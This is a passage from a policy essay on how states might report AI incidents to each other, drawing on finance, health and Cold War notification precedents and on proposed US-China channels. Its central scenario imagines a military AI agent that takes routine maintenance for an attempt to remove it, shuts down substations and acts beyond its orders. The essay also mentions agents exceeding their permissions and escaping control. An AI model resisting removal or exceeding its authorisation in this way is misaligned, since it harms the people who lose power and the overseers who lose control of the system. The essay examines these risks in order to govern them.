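Gomez and colleagues propose a remedy from finance. Banks always lose some money to fraud, so they do not treat every stolen card as an emergency. They compare their losses with a normal level and escalate when the losses exceed an agreed tolerance. The Bank of England similarly requires financial firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. For AI, the reportable event would be an abnormal change in how often a harm occurs, how severe it is or how it is distributed.

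They would introduce this in three steps. First, developers and governments have to agree on categories, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures cover overlapping but different things. Developers then have to measure continuously, rather than publish occasional studies as they do today. A tolerance can be set only after that, such as a sudden rise above the normal level, a sustained increase or a fixed ceiling.

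Suppose states count how often AI agents exceed their permissions. In a normal month this happens in 40 of every 100,000 tasks, and chance alone can move the figure up or down by about six. The agreement requires a report if one month's figure exceeds 52 or the three-month average exceeds 46. One state's figures for the next six months are 41, 39, 43, 45, 47 and 49. No month exceeds 52, but the average of the last three is 47, so the state has to report in the sixth month.

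The state should also report if the total stays the same but the cases become more severe or widespread. For example, it should report if the number of cases affecting somebody else's computers rises from the usual two out of 40 to eight, or if a failure that one developer used to have appears at five developers.

The choice of the normal level matters most when a change is slow. Suppose the rate starts at 40 and rises by 10% a year, and states must report only if it is more than 15% above the previous year's level. No state would ever have to report, even though the rate would reach about 104 after ten years. If states compared the rate with the original 40 instead, they would have to report in the second year, when it reached 48. An agreement meant to catch a gradual loss of control therefore needs a fixed starting point or a ceiling, which the parties can change only by an open decision.

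One measure would not be enough. In the example of the banks and hospitals, the AI systems never exceed their permissions, because people keep granting them more. States would also have to measure how many important decisions take effect without a person checking them, how often human checks change the result, and whether an organization could still work for a week without its AI. Even these figures can mislead, because an employee who approves 500 decisions an hour would count as a human check despite having only about seven seconds for each decision.

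Better detection can also make a problem seem to be getting worse. Anthropic's count of serious incidents rose from three to four because it found an older one. States would have to explain how they obtained their figures and, where possible, apply new methods to old records.

The most serious objection is that the data belong to a few private companies. Gomez and colleagues warn that if nobody agrees on common definitions first, each developer will in effect choose its own normal level. They also think too few AI incidents have been recorded for a meaningful baseline, and that developers will probably have to combine their data. A tolerance set now would be partly a guess.

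### How health authorities combine statistics and warnings

Public health has long used two kinds of surveillance. Villarreal distinguishes routine surveillance from event-based surveillance, which serves emergencies. Delegates to the international sanitary conferences of the 19th century already wanted governments to report both ordinary disease figures, which reveal long-term trends, and extraordinary events that might need urgent action.

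Influenza reporting combines routine reports with urgent notifications. Laboratories in many countries send WHO regular figures and virus samples from ordinary flu seasons, and experts use them to choose the strains for the next vaccine. Countries must also notify WHO immediately of even a single human case of a new subtype. Without the routine figures, doctors would find it harder to tell an unusual season from an ordinary bad one.

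Routine figures do not have to be complete. Villarreal points out that practically no health system can detect every case of a disease, and that many deliberately do not try. Similarly, AI developers could examine a random sample of their agents' work each month, which would be cheaper than checking everything and would expose less private data. A sample can show a trend but is likely to miss a single rare disaster, so it could not replace the search for hidden incidents.

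Drug resistance is the best test of whether warnings about events can deal with a slow problem, and on the whole they have dealt with it poorly. They help when something new appears. In November 2015, researchers announced that they had found a gene in China that lets bacteria survive colistin, an antibiotic of last resort. Laboratories elsewhere then knew what to look for, and when they searched their stored samples, they found that the gene had already spread to other countries. The announcement had come too late to keep it in one place.

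A notification also cannot show that the share of infections resistant to a common antibiotic has risen from 10% to 30% over a decade. WHO set up a separate system in 2015 to collect statistics on resistance, and countries take part voluntarily. Resistance remains a major problem, so measuring it is not enough to stop it, but health ministries need the figures to tell which drugs are failing and whether their policies are helping.

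### Where notification has to give way to measurement

A notification is the right tool if other states can act on it within days. For example, they can revoke passwords after an escape or replace software after a near miss. But they can do very little that quickly about another country's banks checking 2% fewer decisions than last year. For gradual changes like that, states need figures at regular intervals, and only an abnormal change should lead to a notice.

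The following article is illustrative, like the earlier samples. An annex would define the measures and their limits.

> At least every three months, each state shall collect the agreed measures of how often AI systems act outside their permissions and how far people still supervise them. It shall send the results to the other parties and explain how it obtained them. A state shall notify the other parties when a measure passes its limit, when its average over three periods passes a lower limit, or when the cases become markedly more severe or appear in new sectors or countries. The parties shall compare each result with the levels of both the first year and the previous year, and may change a limit only by a published decision. Within 60 days of such a notice, the parties shall meet to discuss its causes and possible responses.

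The response in paragraph 4 is deliberately slow, because a gradual loss of control calls for changes in law and in how organizations work, not emergency teams. The meeting may also end in disagreement, since one government may see having fewer human checks as a danger while another may see it as a way to make public services cheaper.

States would do well to start measuring how much people supervise AI decisions before they agree on the limits. If they take the first figures only after people have stopped supervising most of these decisions, that level of supervision will become the baseline, and later reports will show nothing unusual.

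## Whether the duty works among rival AI powers

When an AI system escapes human control, the governments it threatens usually all want to stop it. But in a conflict among rival AI powers, a government may owe a warning to a state it is preparing to fight. The nuclear and health rules are poor templates here because both are designed for accidents that begin in a known place.

### An accident or an order

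The Early Notification Convention applies only to accidents. If a government ordered an AI agent to attack a foreign network, a duty modeled on the convention would not require it to notify anyone. That gap matters little in itself, since an attacker would be unlikely to report its own attack. The bigger problem is that the victim often cannot tell an attack from an accident, because a substation outage looks the same whether the agent followed its orders or went beyond them.

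Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that governments may have too little time and information to tell an accident from an attack, and so may retaliate for an accident. The Chinese government expressed a similar fear in a 2021 paper on military AI, which mentions "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

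The assumption about place fails too. A damaged reactor is in a known location, but an AI agent can work through rented servers in several countries, and Hugging Face could not say whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. WHO sends a verification request to the state where an outbreak is happening, but the state where a cyberattack does its damage is the victim and may know least about the cause. An AI body would have to question the states the attack might have come from, and a state that had ordered it could truthfully reply that it knew of no accident.

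### A power cut between rivals

Suppose that state A's military has hidden an AI agent in the network of state B's power company, with orders only to watch. At 02:00 the agent mistakes routine maintenance for an attempt to remove it and shuts down several substations, cutting power to two million people in B. A's officers notice at 02:40. They can no longer reach the agent, but they know a command that B's engineers could enter on site to stop it. At 04:00 those engineers find the agent and trace it to servers that A's military has used before.

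A has to decide whether to say anything. The answer would be easier if the agent had escaped from a private company.

| Effect of a notice | If A's military ran the agent | If the agent escaped from a company |
|---|---|---|
| Time | B can stop the agent at once | The same |
| Denial of intent | Hard to believe, because A had already broken in | Easier to believe, because the company can show its records |
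| Admission | A concedes that it broke into B's grid | A concedes that it supervised the company badly |
| Revealed capability | B learns how A got in and closes the route | Little that B's experts could not find out themselves |

Whether B believes a denial depends on how often an attacker would send the same one. Suppose B's analysts initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect A to send a denial after 80% of accidents, and after 20% of attacks as a cover story. Out of 100 such power cuts, B would then receive 40 honest denials and 10 false ones, so a denial raises its estimate of an accident from 50% to 80%. The other rows use the same method, and their numbers are also invented.

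| What A does | How often after an accident | How often after an attack | B's estimate that it was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a bare denial | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Says nothing | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Sends a bare denial, when attackers routinely do so too | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Sends a denial and the command that stops the agent | 60% | 2% | 97% |

A denial alone is no evidence of innocence if attackers send one as often as everyone else. Sending the stop command is much more convincing because it would end a real attack, but it is not proof, since an attacker might give up one agent to protect ten others.

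Once states normally report their accidents, a state that stays silent also looks more suspicious. This gives A a reason to notify B, but the suspicion is dangerous if A has not yet detected the malfunction, as in the first 40 minutes of the example. B should therefore ask A for an explanation before it treats A's silence as a sign of guilt.

A recent promise by the United States and China could make the admission even harder. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). If one of them later reported that a military AI agent had acted on its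 own, it would also be admitting to breaking the promise. The other might doubt the report, taking the promise as evidence that a human had made the decision.

### What happens if military systems are left out

The easiest way to get rival powers to sign an AI agreement is to exclude military systems. The nuclear convention makes reporting of weapons accidents voluntary, and Russia is not known to have made any such reports, even after the explosion at Nyonoksa.

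Excluding military systems would also make military AI accidents look more deliberate. If A had to report its companies' accidents but not its military's, B would take silence as a sign that a military system was responsible. Because military systems usually act on orders, B would then be more likely to suspect an attack, and that mistake could start a war.

The boundary between civilian and military incidents would also be hard to enforce. Armed forces use models that private companies develop, and a government could classify an embarrassing incident as military as soon as its defense ministry took over the investigation.

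Still, a general duty to report military incidents to every party would probably keep the United States, China and Russia out of the agreement, so the sample trigger clause makes such reports voluntary. A narrower duty between two rivals may be more realistic. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted one in 1971.

### What the United States and the Soviet Union agreed

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams by messenger. The ambassador later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat on the way. The US and Soviet governments set up a hotline the next year. According to Lawfare, leaders used it to try to calm several later crises, including the Six-Day War of 1967.

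The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents created a duty to notify, which the hotline had not. Each side must immediately tell the other about any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might set off one of its nuclear weapons and could create a risk of nuclear war. It must also report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create the same risk. It must announce planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

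The duty to report unexplained warnings is the most useful precedent for AI because it falls on the side that feels threatened. In the example, B would have to tell A at 04:00 what it had found, which would also alert A to the malfunction if A's officers had missed it.

There is little public record of the 1971 agreement being used. The closest example is probably from October 1986, when the Soviet Union told the United States about a fire on a Soviet missile submarine in the Atlantic, though it is unclear whether the Soviets did so under the agreement.

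In 1988, the *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (U.S. Department of State) extended the advance notices to every launch of a long-range missile from land or a submarine. It requires at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area. For a submarine, the sender need only name a body of water or a quarter of an ocean, so the other side learns that the launch is planned but not exactly where the submarine is. Similarly, a state could give the dates of a large test of hacking agents and the internet addresses it would use, without describing the model.

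These notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed to create in 1987. One is in the US State Department and the other in the Russian defense ministry. The American staff work around the clock, translate each message immediately and pass it to the agencies that need it. The two centers test the line every two hours (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023, in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*).

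The centers exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year. Most messages are routine, and the sender does not need a minister's approval for each one. This is probably why the exchanges continued through the worst period in US-Russian relations since the Cold War. In 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States sent 1,182 notices under New START, the treaty limiting both countries' nuclear arsenals, and received 891. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, but both sides committed to keep sending launch notices.

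Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that it is hard to prove that any of this prevented a war. They rely mainly on two episodes. In one, the United States put its forces on high alert after the attacks of 11 September 2001, while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. The State Department used its center to tell Russia that the alert was not directed at it.

In 1995, by contrast, Norway told the Russian foreign ministry that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice did not go through the centers and never reached the defense ministry. Russia's warning system detected the rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases.

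The Cold War agreements therefore provide what the nuclear and health templates lack: a duty that covers weapons, a way for the side that feels threatened to ask questions, advance notice of alarming but harmless activities, and a communication line in daily use. But each side in the Cold War could watch the other's missiles with radar and satellites, so a false launch notice was likely to be discovered. Under an AI agreement, B would have no comparable way to see what A had ordered its agent to do.

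The record is also less encouraging for cyber incidents, which resemble AI incidents more closely. The United States and Russia have been able to exchange cybersecurity notices through the centers since 2013. From 2017 to 2022, the American center handled only 26 cybersecurity messages with Russia and all other countries combined, compared with nearly 12,900 messages under New START. Governments readily reported missile movements that the other side could see anyway, but rarely used the centers to communicate about hacking.

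### What the US-China channel might cover

Lonergan classifies the US-China channel for AI incidents as a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. It has no enforcement or verification.

Neither government has published a list of the events it should cover, but American officials have mentioned threats to national security and incidents involving each country's own models. Before the September summit, they reportedly planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents (Stanciuc). China's official statement on the summit refers more generally to preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI and keeping it under human control.

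Xiao is more specific and would include major safety incidents, unexpected behavior by leading models, significant AI-enabled cyber events, large failures affecting critical infrastructure, and software vulnerabilities. The power cut would qualify whether or not anyone had ordered it.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an American proposal by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends a voluntary channel between civilian agencies for malfunctions, thefts, loss of control and misuse by criminals or terrorists. Clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state would be handled elsewhere. Leaving out accusations makes it easier for technical staff to keep talking, but a new incident might not fit this division because the state that detects it may not yet know whether it is adversarial. The channel should therefore accept unexplained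 incidents and move them elsewhere only after both sides have had a chance to explain.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose handling military AI "in the physical world", such as drones, through existing defense channels. Their new dialogue would include military cybersecurity officials, define incidents and review them afterwards. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced a separate plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. If the civilian and military channels stay separate, a message about the power cut could end up in neither, much like the Norwegian notice in 1995.

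The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit, concentrates on preparation. It has a project to build a communications system that would keep working in a conflict. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) recommend regular, structured talks on loss of control. They took to China a method for spotting early signs of loss of control, which IST had adapted from intelligence agencies. If both governments agreed on those signs in advance, B could check A's explanation against them.

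### The calls that nobody answered

American officials called Beijing on the leaders' hotline after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001. Elmgren and Koh report that nobody answered either time. A separate telephone link between the defense ministries went unused during US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. A call on that link requires 48 hours' notice, which is far too long to wait when an AI agent is still spreading.

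In 2022 China canceled several military dialogues to protest Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. A government could easily refuse to answer a leaders' hotline for the same reason, because answering is a political act in a way that a technician's acknowledgment of a routine message is not. This is a reason to model an AI incident channel on the nuclear risk reduction centers, with daily tests and regular notices about minor incidents. However, Gottemoeller and Zhukov caution that the Chinese government is not used to routine communications without constant oversight by superiors.

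The record may be too pessimistic a guide. In 1999 and 2001 China was angry about something the United States had already done, and talking could not undo it. If an AI agent were shutting down Chinese hospitals, Beijing would need the technical details and would have a strong reason to answer. The greater risk is that China has a warning to give during a quarrel over Taiwan and withholds it.

Each government also needs an office with authority to act on a message. No single American institution is clearly responsible for talks with China on reducing AI risks, and China has a similar problem, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. For this role, Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department, which already runs a risk reduction center, and China's foreign ministry, each with technical help from the agency that tests models or regulates AI in its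 country.

### Countries outside the channel

Suppose B's power company also supplies a smaller neighbor, C, and D's power company uses the same control software as B's. If A notified only B, C would not know why its hospitals had lost power, and D would not know that its software had the same weakness. If the Soviet Union had warned only the United States about Chernobyl, Sweden and Poland would have been in a similar position.

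Elmgren and Koh defend a channel between only the United States and China because the two countries lead in AI and a small group is easier to coordinate, though they would leave it open for others to join later. A smaller group may also be more candid. One government might privately tell the other that its military had lost control of an AI agent, but it would be much less likely to tell a hundred governments.

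The two powers could share the technical part of a notice with other countries without sharing the admission of responsibility. Within hours, every country at risk should be told how to identify the agent, which software is affected and which command stops the agent. Only B needs to know who placed the agent in its grid and why. The US risk reduction center shows that a channel built for two countries can expand, since it now exchanges messages with more than 50 other partners.

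Third states can also provide information. If the agent had worked through servers in D, officials there could examine them and might be able to confirm when A lost contact. B would have more reason to believe D's account than A's.

### When a notice calms a crisis and when it makes one worse

An honest notice from A is most useful when B is close to retaliating. It gives B's leaders a reason to wait and its engineers a way to restore the power. It also reduces the chance of a third party starting a war by attacking B from A's servers, because A could offer its records before B responded.

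A false notice could do serious harm. A state could claim that an ongoing attack was a malfunction in order to delay its rival's defenses, or it could pass off a series of small attacks as accidents. In 1962 Soviet officials privately assured the Kennedy administration that there were no offensive missiles in Cuba, and the discovery of the missiles made later assurances harder to believe. If a state were caught lying over an AI channel, its rival would probably doubt the next honest warning too.

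Even a true notice can cause a crisis. If B had blamed the power cut on a storm, it would learn from A's message that a rival had broken into its grid. A might also mix a threat into the warning by describing its agent's abilities in more detail than B needed. B's questions could show A which parts of the operation B had detected.

On balance, the duty is worth having between rivals that are not yet fighting, provided that each notice contains something the recipient can check and never requires it to weaken its defences. For example, if state A sends state B a command for stopping an AI agent, B can enter it and see whether the agent stops. If the agent does not stop, B has lost a few minutes and learned that A's message was a mistake or a lie.

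The following article is illustrative and would suit an agreement between two rivals.

> 1. If a civilian or military AI system under a state's control acts without orders in a way that could lead to armed conflict with the other party, the state shall tell that party immediately and provide any means it has of stopping the system. It need not explain what the system was for.
>
> 2. If a state detects an unexplained act by an AI system that could lead to armed conflict, and suspects the other party, it shall ask that party for an explanation. The other party shall acknowledge the question within one hour.
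>
> 3. A state shall give notice at least 24 hours before a test or exercise that the other party could mistake for an attack by an AI system.
>
> 4. The parties shall send every other state at risk the technical signs it needs to defend itself. They may keep the rest of a notice confidential.
>
> 5. Nothing in this article limits a state's right to defend itself.

The article would do little once a war had begun. Each side would be deliberately attacking the other's networks, and neither could safely assume that a particular failure was an accident. The risk reduction centers have the same limit. Gottemoeller and Zhukov note that the centers gave the United States no way to deal with Russia's deliberate nuclear threats over Ukraine, because their founders designed them to prevent misunderstandings.
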